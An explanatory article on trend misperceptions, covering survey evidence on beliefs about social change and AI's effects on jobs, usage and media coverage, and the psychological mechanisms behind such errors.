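# How misperceptions of trends affect public judgments of AI's benefits and risks

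## What counts as being wrong about a trend?

A trend misperception is a belief about how something has changed over time that differs from the measured change. Examples include believing that poverty has grown in a country where it has shrunk, or that fewer Americans use chatbots now than two years ago. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study these errors by comparing survey answers with records. People often err in the same direction, so the public as a whole can be wrong. Pollsters now ask the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) is taking jobs, how fast it is improving and how dangerous it is. Politicians hear the answers while they decide how to regulate AI, and it matters to them whether those answers rest on an accurate picture of what has happened so far.

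The economists Bursztyn and Yang reviewed research on how people see one another and found that people in many societies misjudge what others think, what they do and even who they are. Being wrong about change can cause a separate harm. In *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues that people who are unsure how to act copy those around them, and that they respond to changes in behaviour as well as to the behaviour itself. Someone who wrongly thinks that fascism is gaining followers may become slightly more likely to follow it.

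A researcher can call a belief wrong only by comparing it with the ground truth, which is the best available measurement of the quantity, together with that measurement's uncertainty. The perception gap is the difference between what people believe and the ground truth for the same quantity, place and period.

A person can be wrong about the level of something but right about how much it has changed, or the reverse. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported a finding by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up 16 points from 33% two years earlier. Someone who guesses 50% for the earlier year and 66% for the later one is 17 points too high both times but exactly right about the trend. Someone who guesses 45% and then 49% is right about the present level but misses three quarters of the rise. The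 error about the trend is (B₂ − B₁) − (T₂ − T₁), where B is the believed value and T is the true one, so the same error in both years cancels out. A survey that measures only beliefs about the present therefore cannot reveal a trend misperception.

One person's error may be noise, but an error is systematic when it runs in the same direction across many people, so that averaging their answers does not remove it. Suppose the true value is T and person i answers T + b + eᵢ, where b is an error everyone shares and eᵢ is a personal error that averages to zero across the population. With a few thousand respondents, the personal errors nearly cancel and the average answer is close to T + b. A larger sample only makes the estimate of T + b more precise. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) reports a clear case among American politicians who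 estimated opinion in their own constituencies. State legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Noise would have scattered their guesses on both sides of the truth, and wishful thinking would have pushed Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions.

A wrong answer to a survey question may not express a belief at all. Someone with no view who picks an option to get to the next screen looks the same in the results as someone who is misinformed. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, showed that surveys mostly fail to identify firm, confidently held false beliefs. Even respondents who claimed 100% certainty in a falsehood about a familiar topic such as climate change often gave unstable answers. Offering "not sure" as an answer catches some of the people with no view. Pew Research Center (2026) offered it when asking about AI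 and jobs in June 2026, and counted the "not sure" answers, 14% of the total, separately from skipped questions.

### Four kinds of answer to one question

A pollster can ask "Is AI taking people's jobs?" in four ways, and only some of the answers can be shown to be wrong.

| Kind of answer | The jobs question in that form | What a researcher can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the present level | What share of layoffs is due to AI? | Current records |
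| Belief about past change | Does AI cause more layoffs now than in 2023? | Records for both years |
| Forecast | Will AI lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years? | The outcome, once the 20 years are up |
| Valuation | Does the spread of AI make you more concerned than excited? | Nothing directly, only the beliefs behind it |

Scoring a belief about the present is harder than it looks. Calculating the share of layoffs due to AI requires both the total number of layoffs and the number caused by AI. The total is easy to find. James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, cite an official count of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in the United States in March 2026. But to count those caused by AI, someone has to judge the cause of each one. Other questions about the present are too vague to score, even with complete records. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia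 asked 2,632 employed adults how much they agreed that AI is affecting their own job and that it is affecting the job market as a whole. They tended to disagree with the first statement and agree with the second. Neither statement specifies how large an effect must be, so nobody can mark either answer wrong.

Checking a belief about past change requires two measurements taken in the same way. James and Pendell report such measurements from the polling company Gallup. The share of US employees who said their employer was cutting staff nearly tripled between mid-2022 and the third quarter of 2025, and was about 21% in early 2026. A worker who thinks downsizing has spread since 2022 is right by this measure, but these figures cannot be used to test the further claim that AI caused the increase.

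A forecast can't be judged until the period it covers has passed. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Job losses in 2026, whether low or high, would not show whether they were right. Shorter forecasts can be checked sooner. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* compared two yearly waves of a business survey. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce head count at their organisation within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. This is a reasonable way to score a forecast, although the 2026 respondents may not be the same people who made the prediction. It is weak evidence about the 20-year forecast, which different people made about a whole economy.

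The same Pew respondents also gave a valuation, with 52% saying they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Two people can agree on every figure about AI and still weigh faster medical research against lost work differently, without either making a factual mistake. But a valuation can be based on a factual mistake. Suppose a woman is concerned about AI because she thinks it causes half of all layoffs. That belief is false on any current count, so the reason she gave for her concern is wrong. This doesn't make the concern itself false, and she may well have other reasons for it.

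A person's valuation is a fact that other people can be wrong about. When Pew first asked in 2021, 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. A commentator who says that public concern has fallen since then holds an ordinary trend misperception, in this case about other people's feelings. The politicians Broockman and Skovron studied made a similar mistake about the level of public opinion at one point in time.

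Headline writers often switch between these forms. The title of the Pew article goes on to call young adults "concerned it will take jobs", which combines two separate questions, one about feelings towards AI in daily life and one about the number of jobs in 20 years. A respondent could expect fewer jobs and look forward to it. One of the article's charts is headed "More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago", but respondents chose the option "fewer jobs". These also differ, because AI could take many people's jobs while new jobs keep the total number the same.

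Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) is harder to interpret, because fearing that something could happen involves partly predicting it and partly dreading it. Someone who worries a lot about a 5% risk can say yes to that question, and so can someone who is calm and thinks it nearly certain. Wilkins's *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work for 20 Percent of Jobs* reports a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos in which one in five full-time workers said that AI had taken over parts of their job. The headline is literally defensible, but a hurried reader will think that a fifth of jobs have gone.

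### When a comparison is fair

A perception gap tells us something only if the belief and the measurement concern the same quantity, the same period and the same population.

The easiest mistake to miss is checking a belief against a statistic that measures something else. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they know had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The article added that, according to research, the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller. That doesn't show the respondents were wrong, because many people can know the same person who lost a job. Fortune (2026) published a survey in which about 3% of employed adults said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. If 3% is the true rate and each respondent considers themselves and nine randomly chosen acquaintances, the chance that at least one of the ten has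 lost a job to AI is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Real acquaintances are not chosen at random, and layoffs cluster in particular firms, so the group would have to be somewhat larger to give the same result. But most people know far more than nine others, so the young adults in the Axios poll could be reporting quite accurately what they have seen.

The same confusion can arise within a single survey. In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 10% of respondents were concerned about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI-related layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. Both answers can be right, because an industry can cut some of its workers while most keep their jobs. The gap does not by itself show that respondents are deceiving themselves.

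Another problem with the 3% figure is that the survey covered only people in work, so it left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not yet found another. The age of the people counted matters as much. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) cites Pew figures showing that 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 have used an AI chatbot, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. A student who guesses from friends that two thirds of people have used one is right about those friends, but the guess is far too high for older people. Polls can also reach an unrepresentative group, so it matters whether a survey uses a probability sample, which is drawn at random from the population, or a panel that anyone can join.

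Whether an answer about AI is right can depend on the date. Someone who said in June 2026 that a third of American adults use chatbots gave the correct answer for 2024. Professionals also mix up periods. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that chief financial officers' plans implied the loss of about 502,000 roles to AI that year, and called this a ninefold increase on the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025. This compares a forecast with a count. The two figures may also measure different things, since a firm can cut a role without a layoff by not replacing someone who retires.

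Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if the measurements are late or incomplete. The survey of finance officers found that perceived productivity gains from AI were larger than measured gains, and the researchers thought a delay was the likely explanation. If so, some of those executives were early rather than wrong. Layoff counts leave out graduates whom firms never hired because software now does the work. Employers may also blame AI for cuts that had other causes, or not mention AI when it was the cause. If the public believes AI has eliminated more jobs than the records show, it may be exaggerating, or it may have noticed losses that the records omit, and the size of the gap is not enough to determine which.

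### AI terms, and how many people use AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines generative AI as AI that creates new content, such as text, images or audio, by learning patterns from existing data. Chatbots like ChatGPT are its best-known form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as AI that plans towards a goal, works through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight. Bengio and colleagues define a deepfake as AI-generated sound or imagery of people saying or doing things they never did, or of events that never occurred. The European Union's legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, also covers objects and places, but it requires that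 the content would falsely appear authentic. An obvious spoof of a president could therefore be a deepfake under the first definition but not the second, so any count of deepfakes depends on the definition used. AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up. Because it includes tasks that AI would only speed up, a high score does not predict that the job will disappear.

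By late 2026 a large part of the world's population uses AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Within one country, the share of people who use AI depends heavily on what counts as use. A February 2026 YouGov poll found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly. About half of the adults in the Epoch AI and Ipsos survey had used it in the past week. Among public-sector workers in several countries, 74% had used AI at work at some point, including 11% who had since stopped, though that sample does not represent the public workforce as a whole. So a person who guesses that a quarter of Americans use AI is about right if "use" means regular use, but nearly 40 points too low if it means having ever tried it.

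## How well do people judge long-run change?

Studies of how people see social change support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people's estimates of how much something has changed are very inaccurate. The second is that people have a pessimistic trend bias, a tendency to think things have improved less, or worsened more, than they really have. Someone who exaggerates every change, good or bad, estimates change poorly but doesn't have a pessimistic bias.

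### How far off the estimates are

In 2022, Mastroianni and the psychologist Jason Dana published a test of how well people judge changes in American public opinion. According to *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, they first asked 150 people to name three social topics on which opinion had changed over the past 50 years. They then looked for questions on those topics that pollsters had asked nationally representative samples at least twice, ten or more years apart, in the same or nearly the same words, and found 51. Another 943 Americans, recruited online to mirror the population, each saw 20 of these questions and estimated what percentage of people had given a particular answer in the earliest and latest years on record.

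One item concerned support for limiting immigration, which fell in the polls from 42% to 35%, a drop of 7 points. The average guess was a rise from about 42% to about 56%, or 14 points, so the error about the trend was 21 points. Respondents had the starting level right, so the whole error came from their estimate for the later date. They also wrongly believed that a minority view had become a majority view.

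The average guess was wrong on 49 of the 51 questions. On 57% of the questions, people got the direction right but overestimated the change. On 20% they got the direction wrong, and on another 20% they underestimated the change. They underestimated it most on interracial marriage. In 1990, between 40% and 50% of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian. That share has since fallen to single digits.

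The figure of 49 out of 51 sounds worse than it is, because even a small error can count as bias. Mastroianni and Dana counted an average as biased if it differed from the true change by more than chance would explain, and about 370 people answered each question. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of, say, 25 points, chance would usually move the average of 370 guesses by no more than about 2.5 points, so a miss of 3 points would count as bias.

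Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, objected to this standard. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data together with two other American datasets, 2,236 participants in all, and asked whether people knew which attitudes had moved most and in which direction. In each dataset, the average perceived change correlated with the actual change at between 0.71 and 0.72. Among people who guessed that an attitude had changed, 70% got the direction right. In one dataset, respondents chose from five options, ranging from a fall of 15 points or more to a rise of 15 points or more, and their answers closely matched those of people who estimated percentages.

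These results are compatible with large errors, because a correlation stays the same when every estimate is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. If people doubled every true change and then added ten points, their estimates would still have a correlation of 1 with the truth. A correlation of 0.71 means that actual change accounts for about half of the variation in perceived change across questions (0.71² ≈ 0.50). People can tell fairly well which attitudes changed a lot, but they are poor at judging the size of the changes.

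Chance is also too weak a baseline for the 70% figure. Mastroianni and Dana found that people overestimate how far opinion has shifted in a liberal direction. Opinion probably has become more liberal overall, so anyone who answered "more liberal" every time would often be right about the direction. Vartanova and colleagues reply that their participants could tell fast changes from slow ones, which someone following that rule could not. They concede that people underestimate the fastest changes, such as the rise in support for gay marriage, and that people's perceptions of opinion change on gun laws and climate change differ more seriously from the polls.

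People exaggerate a shift that liberals would welcome and conservatives would regret, so the error is not pessimism. Yet supporters and opponents of an opinion made much the same mistakes about its history.

### Where people see decline

Pollsters find pessimism most easily when they ask about society as a whole. In 2015 YouGov asked more than 18,000 adults in several countries whether the world was getting better or worse. In *Many people are individually optimistic but think the world is falling apart*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie reports that only a few percent of people in France, Australia, Germany and Britain said it was getting better. The question is too vague for answers to be scored as right or wrong, since respondents could weigh wars against child mortality however they liked.

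Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, studied the belief that people are becoming less moral. They collected 177 questions that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morals had changed. A majority reported decline on 84% of the questions, and the proportion of people reporting decline stayed about the same over the 70 years. A majority also reported decline on 86% of 58 similar questions from 59 other countries. They also asked 698 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020.

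There are no official statistics on kindness, so Mastroianni and Gilbert used surveys to look for moral change. They reasoned that if morals had been declining for decades, people's reports about the present should have become steadily worse. They found 107 questions that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years, answered by about 4.5 million people between 1965 and 2020. Many asked about specific events, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue in the past year. On average, the survey year explained less than 0.3% of the variance in the answers.

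That is good evidence against a collapse, but it does not rule out a modest decline. If 55% of people said yes in one survey and 50% in an equally large later one, the year would explain only about 0.25% of the variance in answers. Laboratory evidence makes even a modest decline less likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, players cooperated more often in 2017 than in 1956, although most people believe cooperation has declined.

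The dates people give for the start of the decline are also hard to reconcile with a real decline. Participants gave people in the year of their own birth an average rating of 5.13, almost the same as the 5.14 they gave people 20 years earlier. They thought the decline began after they were born. That would put its start around 1951 for a 70-year-old and around 1991 for a 30-year-old, but a real decline would have started at the same time for both.

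Beliefs about official statistics are easier to check. In *Are Progressives in Denial About Progress?*, Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock surveyed a sample recruited to represent the US population, with about 50% leaning Democratic and 45% Republican. They asked about trends over roughly 20 years, including poverty, average wages and the share of women with a college degree. Kelly (2023) reported in *Study* that most respondents thought things had got worse on 22 of 24 questions. For example, they believed that the life expectancy of a Black American child had fallen by one or two years between 2005 and 2017, when it had risen by two.

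Mitchell and Tetlock tested the theory that people keep up cheerful illusions about progress because these give them an excuse not to support reform. They found nearly the opposite across ideological and demographic groups, which also counts against the idea that people adjust their view of the past to suit their politics.

Quizzes about the whole world give similar results. In *Factfulness* (2018), the Swedish physician Hans Rosling describes a test that his foundation, Gapminder, gave to about 12,000 people in 14 countries. It had twelve questions with three possible answers each, so random guessing would get four right on average, but people averaged two. Only 7% knew that the share of the world's population in extreme poverty had almost halved in 20 years.

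People who know more about past progress tend to be more hopeful about future progress. Ritchie cites a survey that asked about trends such as child mortality and extreme poverty. Of the people who got every answer wrong, 17% thought the world would be better off in future, compared with 62% of those who got more than five right. Knowledge may make people more hopeful, but people who are already hopeful may also score higher because they pick the positive answers, which are usually correct in such a quiz.

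Graham found that wrong survey answers are often unstable guesses, and this applies to all these quizzes. The belief in moral decline seems firmer than most, because it persisted when Mastroianni and Gilbert gave people an incentive to answer accurately.

### Good for me, bad for the country

Many people who think their country is doing badly say their own lives are going well. Ritchie charts an Ipsos survey in which people in 30 countries looked back on 2025. Everywhere except Singapore, more people called it a bad year for their country than for themselves and their family. In France the figures were 85% and 45%, and in the Netherlands 60% and about 30%. Among Britons, 58% thought 2026 would be a better year for them, but only 32% thought Britons overall would start to feel more optimistic about the country's long-term future. In the United States, 49% say crime is an extremely or very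 serious problem nationally, and 12% say so about their own area.

People's answers about their own lives and about their country can both be right, as when workers expect layoffs in their industry but don't fear for their own jobs. The answers conflict only when the national figure is the sum of the personal ones, as it is with happiness. In the comparison Ritchie charts, South Koreans guessed that 25% of their compatriots would call themselves happy, and 90% did. Unless South Koreans greatly overstate their own happiness to pollsters, the guess was 65 points too low, though this is an error about the level of happiness rather than its trend.

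Mastroianni and Gilbert found the same conflict in beliefs about change. They asked 283 people about individuals who were adults in both 2005 and 2020. Participants thought these people had on average become less kind and honest, by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, but that the ones they knew personally had improved by 0.23 points. Both averages can be right only if the participants happened to know unusually good people. However, participants rated the younger people who had come into their lives since 2005 below the older people who had left, though the gap was smaller than for strangers.

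### Does the choice of questions create the gloom?

A quiz writer who chose mostly surprising improvements would make people look like pessimists even if they had no leaning toward gloom. Suppose people have only a vague idea of each trend and guess a change of cT, where T is the true change and c is a fraction between 0 and 1. Their error is cT − T = −(1 − c)T, so their guess is too gloomy when T is an improvement and too cheerful when it is a deterioration.

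The Gapminder test is open to this objection, because Rosling wanted to show people how much progress they had missed. Its thirteenth question was whether experts expect the climate to get warmer. The right answer was bad news, and most people chose it.

Vague knowledge alone can explain why people underestimate a change, but not why they get its direction wrong. Mitchell and Tetlock's respondents, for example, thought that Black children's life expectancy had fallen when it had risen.

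Mastroianni and Dana's list of topics is slanted in a different way. They asked people to name opinions that had changed, so the list favours topics on which the public believes there has been a lot of change. That would make overestimates common even if people judged other topics better. The wording of questions also affects whether people report moral decline. When pollsters asked about particular groups, 59% of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, 51% said the same of people with physical disabilities, and 50% of gay people.

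A fairer test would mix good and bad news. Diep, Hutcherson and Grossmann (2026), in *Perceived vs. Lived History In Times of Crisis*, asked 644 Americans how thirteen aspects of society had changed during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and report that participants got the direction right for only five. According to Diep (2025), *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times*, participants answered online in April 2021, estimating the changes over the six months and the year following April 2020. Diep scored only twelve of the aspects because there was no reliable measurement of trust in other people. Overall, 49.4% of the answers had the right direction, no better than tossing a coin.

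| Domain | Measured change, six months | Measured change, one year | Participants' sense of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | +10.6% | +4.2% | Better than chance |
| Explicit prejudice | +51.5% | +43.2% | Better than chance |
| Life satisfaction | −0.3% | +9.4% | Better than chance |
| Charitable giving | no data | +457.2% | Better than chance |
| Religiosity | no data | +4.1% | Better than chance |
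| Political polarisation | +6.4% | −2.9% | At chance |
| Trust in institutions | −25.9% | −11.1% | At chance |
| Birth rate | +5.0% | +0.9% | At chance |
| Deaths from all causes | −15.0% | −20.3% | Worse than chance |
| Violent crime | +26.6% | −11.8% | Worse than chance |
| Unemployment | −54.1% | −58.8% | Worse than chance |
| Concern about climate change | +0.1% | −2.1% | Worse than chance |

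The participants scored well on depression and prejudice, which rose, and badly on deaths and unemployment, which fell, just as someone who answered "worse" to everything would. But they were too optimistic about some trends, underestimating the rise in prejudice, the fall in trust in institutions and the six-month rise in violent crime.

This is weak evidence about long-run change, since the longest period was a year. April 2020 was also an awkward starting point, because deaths and unemployment had just risen sharply. A participant who compared 2021 with normal life before the pandemic would say that unemployment had risen, and Diep would mark that wrong. Some of the measurements are also doubtful. A 0.1% change in climate concern is too small to count as a rise or a fall, and it is hard to believe that charitable giving more than quintupled in a year.

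Other studies have found that people are clearly too optimistic about some subjects, including failure rates and gender equality. One of the largest errors concerns race and wealth in the United States. In a lecture summarised by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, the psychologist Jennifer Richeson reported that Americans think Black families had just under half the wealth of White families in 1963 and 90% of it by 2016. The true figures were about 5% and 10%. People therefore believe the gap narrowed by at least 40 percentage points, when it narrowed by about 5. Callaghan, Harouni and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the efficacy of three informational interventions for reducing misperceptions*, showed people data on the wealth gap, and their estimates of inequality stayed higher for at least 18 months. This suggests that many had not known the figures.

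People can underestimate how bad a problem is now and still expect it to get worse. In *Beyond the perception of present economic inequality*, Scatolon, Galdi and colleagues (2026) found that a sample of 600 Italians underestimated how unequal wealth is in Italy today, but viewed the past favorably and expected inequality to grow.

When people know nothing about a historical period, they tend to assume that things improved slightly. Hillman, Antoun and Hauser (2023), in *The Improvement Default*, asked Americans how things had changed during obscure periods, such as how the happiness of Romans changed between 210 and 410 AD. All the periods were ones of decline. On a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 great improvement, the average answer was 4.46. It fell to 3.82 when participants got a short hint about what had happened, such as the sacking of Rome. The result held up in a second experiment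 that reversed the scale and offered $50 for the most accurate answers.

This evidence supports the claim that people track change poorly better than the claim that they err toward pessimism. People misjudge the size of both good and bad changes, although they often know which way public opinion has moved over several decades. They are often pessimistic about strangers' morals and the state of their country, but much less consistently so about other subjects. How common pessimism is overall remains unknown, because none of these researchers chose their questions at random from a full list of social trends.

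## What produces these errors?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people misjudge change, four of which have good experimental support. These four concern what people hear about, what they remember, how they define a problem, and how they turn a vague impression into a percentage. Only some predict pessimism, and their predictions about AI sometimes conflict.

### Bad news and easy examples

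When people judge how common something is, they often go by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this habit in 1973 and called it availability. It works well when the events that are easiest to remember are also the common ones. News coverage breaks that link. A plane crash happens at a definite time and place, so a reporter can write about it the next morning. A slow fall in infant deaths has no such moment, and a daily report on it would hardly change from one day to the next. Someone who follows the news therefore hears of many examples of sudden harm and few of slow improvement, even if every report is accurate.

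Readers' preferences add to this. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 experiments run by Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait. In each experiment, Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed each one to a random group of visitors. In total, about 54,000 headlines drew 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Because editors chose the words, the negative headlines may also have been more dramatic in other ways.

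The effect is small. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 views. All four headlines for one story, about a little girl choosing between cartoon children, contained a negative word, yet their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%. A small advantage could still add up if editors everywhere learn from the same kind of data, and readers add to it by sharing negative articles more, as *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports. Neither study measured how editors decide which stories to cover, the step that matters most for beliefs about trends.

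Until recently, AI coverage was not mostly negative, which is evidence against the idea that bad news explains public worry about AI. Nieman Lab describes a review of 30 earlier studies, most of which found that the media judged AI favourably. Of the 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 covered in *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, 18.3% were positive, 5.1% were negative and the rest were neutral. For the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers hand-coded 498 articles and rated 47% positive and 21% negative, though articles about companies' AI projects are probably more positive than AI coverage in general. *Disappointment or hype?* found a more cautious tone in three leading American dailies, except in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

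In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to judge the tone of articles about AI and other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of North American articles on other subjects and 13% to 15% of AI articles in the other regions. North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, for example about risk or greed. This gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, so most of the extra caution was associated with the general negativity of North American news.

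Media coverage of AI may have become more negative in 2026. The media-monitoring company CARMA analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 leading outlets, according to its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* reports that 57% of the coverage was optimistic. In the third quarter of 2026, fear overtook excitement for the first time, by 38% to 32%, in CARMA's review of 3,481 articles, according to Doglu's *AI Reputation in Media* (2026). Some of this shift could come from the method, since "optimism" and "excitement" are different labels and the samples differ. For example, CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) describes 6,006 articles from 45 markets for the first half of 2026, up from 37 markets in 2025.

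Americans were worried before that quarter began. In June 2026, far more of Pew's respondents were concerned than excited, and Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found the same leaning in all five surveys he compared. Their views cannot simply reflect the average tone of the news. Availability could still contribute, because it doesn't depend on the average. One story about a chatbot that harmed a child may be easier to recall than ten neutral articles about company earnings. A better test would compare how often the media report a particular harm with how often it happens.

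The availability heuristic predicts that people will overestimate sudden AI events that make headlines, such as mass layoffs or deepfake scandals, and underestimate scattered benefits, such as a few minutes saved on a letter. It also predicts some errors in AI's favour. Someone who has read about three scientific breakthroughs may think AI produces them every week.

### How bad memories fade

News can make the present look bad, but to believe in decline a person must also think the past was better. Memory may make the past seem better through the fading affect bias, the tendency for bad feelings about past events to fade faster than good ones. *A Fading Affect Bias First* recounts how psychologists discovered the bias through diaries in which people recorded events in their own lives. According to *Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias*,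 the bias appears within 12 hours, stays constant for three months and then grows, and researchers have found it in various cultures.

Most studies use a weaker method, in which people rate how strongly they remember feeling about an event and how strongly they feel now. A faulty memory of the original feeling could distort the result. Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, also asked people directly how their feelings had changed, and found evidence of the bias that way too.

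An invented example shows how fading memories and selective news could combine. Suppose that after ten years bad memories keep 40% of their force and good ones keep 70%. A man hears about strangers mainly from the news, which gives him eight bad stories for every two good ones. If each story has a force of 1, his impression of strangers today is 2 − 8 = −6. The mix was the same ten years ago, but his memory of it comes to 0.7 × 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −1.8. Strangers therefore seem to him to have become much worse, although nothing has changed.

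Among his friends, the same man sees eight good acts for every two bad ones. His impression of them today is +6, and his memory of them is 0.7 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4.8. His friends therefore seem to have improved. With these rates of fading, the past looks better than the present unless good acts outnumber bad ones by at least two to one.

This matches the contrast Mastroianni and Gilbert found between strangers and acquaintances. They attribute the illusion of moral decline to the same combination of selective news and selective memory. That combination would also explain why participants thought the decline began after they were born, since people have no memories from before then that could fade.

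People are unlikely to correct for the bias, because they expect the reverse. Participants in the experiments in *Time heals all wounds?* expected bad feelings to outlast good ones, and in some experiments they expected bad feelings not to have faded at all after a week.

This explanation is weakest when extended from private life to society, because the studies are about events in people's own lives, and anger about a news story may not fade in the same way. Someone can also remember 2010 warmly and still know that unemployment was high. Fading memories are therefore a better explanation for answers to vague questions, such as whether life used to be better, than for wrong answers about statistics.

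For AI, the mechanism predicts that people will remember life before chatbots as better than they found it at the time. They may forget how much dull paperwork they did, or how little they trusted what they read online, and so blame AI for too much. Researchers could check this by asking people now how they felt about online information in 2021 and comparing the answers with surveys from that year. Anxious people should make this mistake less. *Trait anxiety reduces affective fading for both positive and negative autobiographical memories* (Walker, Yancu and Skowronski, 2014) reports three studies in which good and bad feelings both faded less in more anxious people, and by more similar amounts. If the most anxious people idealised the years before AI the most, something other than this fading would have to explain it.

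### When a problem becomes rarer

People can also misjudge a trend because they change what they count. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. After the first 200 dots, this share fell in steps to 6% for some of the students. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing the original mix did not change their judgments.

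The effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or offered $10 to each of the five most consistent. When the share of blue dots instead rose from 6% to 50%, students became stricter about what they called blue. In another experiment, participants judging computer-generated faces began to see more of the neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare. Participants who reviewed 240 research proposals likewise rejected more of the ambiguous ones after clearly unethical proposals became rare.

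One explanation is that people judge a thing partly by its rank among the things they have seen recently. For example, a dot exactly halfway between purple and blue ranks in the middle when about half of the dots are bluer, but it ranks among the bluest once that share falls to 6%. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite a later experiment by Levari that supports this account. When he widened the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared.

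Outside the laboratory, broadening a definition in this way could hide progress. Suppose a city had 100 assaults a year and now has 50 by the same definition. If residents have begun to count 40 milder incidents as assaults, they will see a fall from 100 to only 90. If they have added more than 50, they will see a rise. Levari and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason so many people believe the world is getting worse.

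Findings about coloured dots may not extend to that belief. The students' judgments shifted within one session, and Albrecht and Spektor say it is unclear whether such shifts last. They also point to studies in which the effect appeared when people judged women's body size but not men's. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the effect reversed when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they became less willing to call an ambiguous item an example of the rare category. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* examines the same question with experts and novices who look for cancerous cells in medical images. People who judge whether their society is becoming more dangerous rarely get such feedback, so they are more likely to widen their definitions.

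The errors that concept change predicts for AI depend on whether the problem is shrinking or growing. If chatbots make fewer factual errors than they used to, users should begin to count vague answers and small omissions as errors, and so underestimate the improvement. If AI-written text is spreading, readers should become stricter about what counts as AI-written and underestimate how far it has spread. Concept change therefore predicts that people will be complacent about a growing AI harm. The people who compile records of AI incidents could also shift their definitions, and the records used to check public perceptions would then be skewed in the same way.

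### Rescaling toward the middle

Americans guess that more than 15% of the population is Muslim, when the true figure is about 1%. In *The psychophysics of society*, Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018) propose that most of the error in such answers comes from how people handle uncertainty, though many commentators attribute it to fear or prejudice. Someone who thinks a group is tiny but isn't sure will hedge by moving their answer towards a more typical figure. This is sensible because it reduces the average error over many such questions, but it also makes people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones.

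The model is

logit(perceived) = γ · logit(true) + (1 − γ) · logit(prior)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The prior is the share a person would expect for a typical group, and γ is the weight they give to their own information. If γ is 1, they report the truth. If γ is 0, they report the prior whatever the truth is. The model assumes that people have accurate information about the group, so any error it predicts comes from hedging alone.

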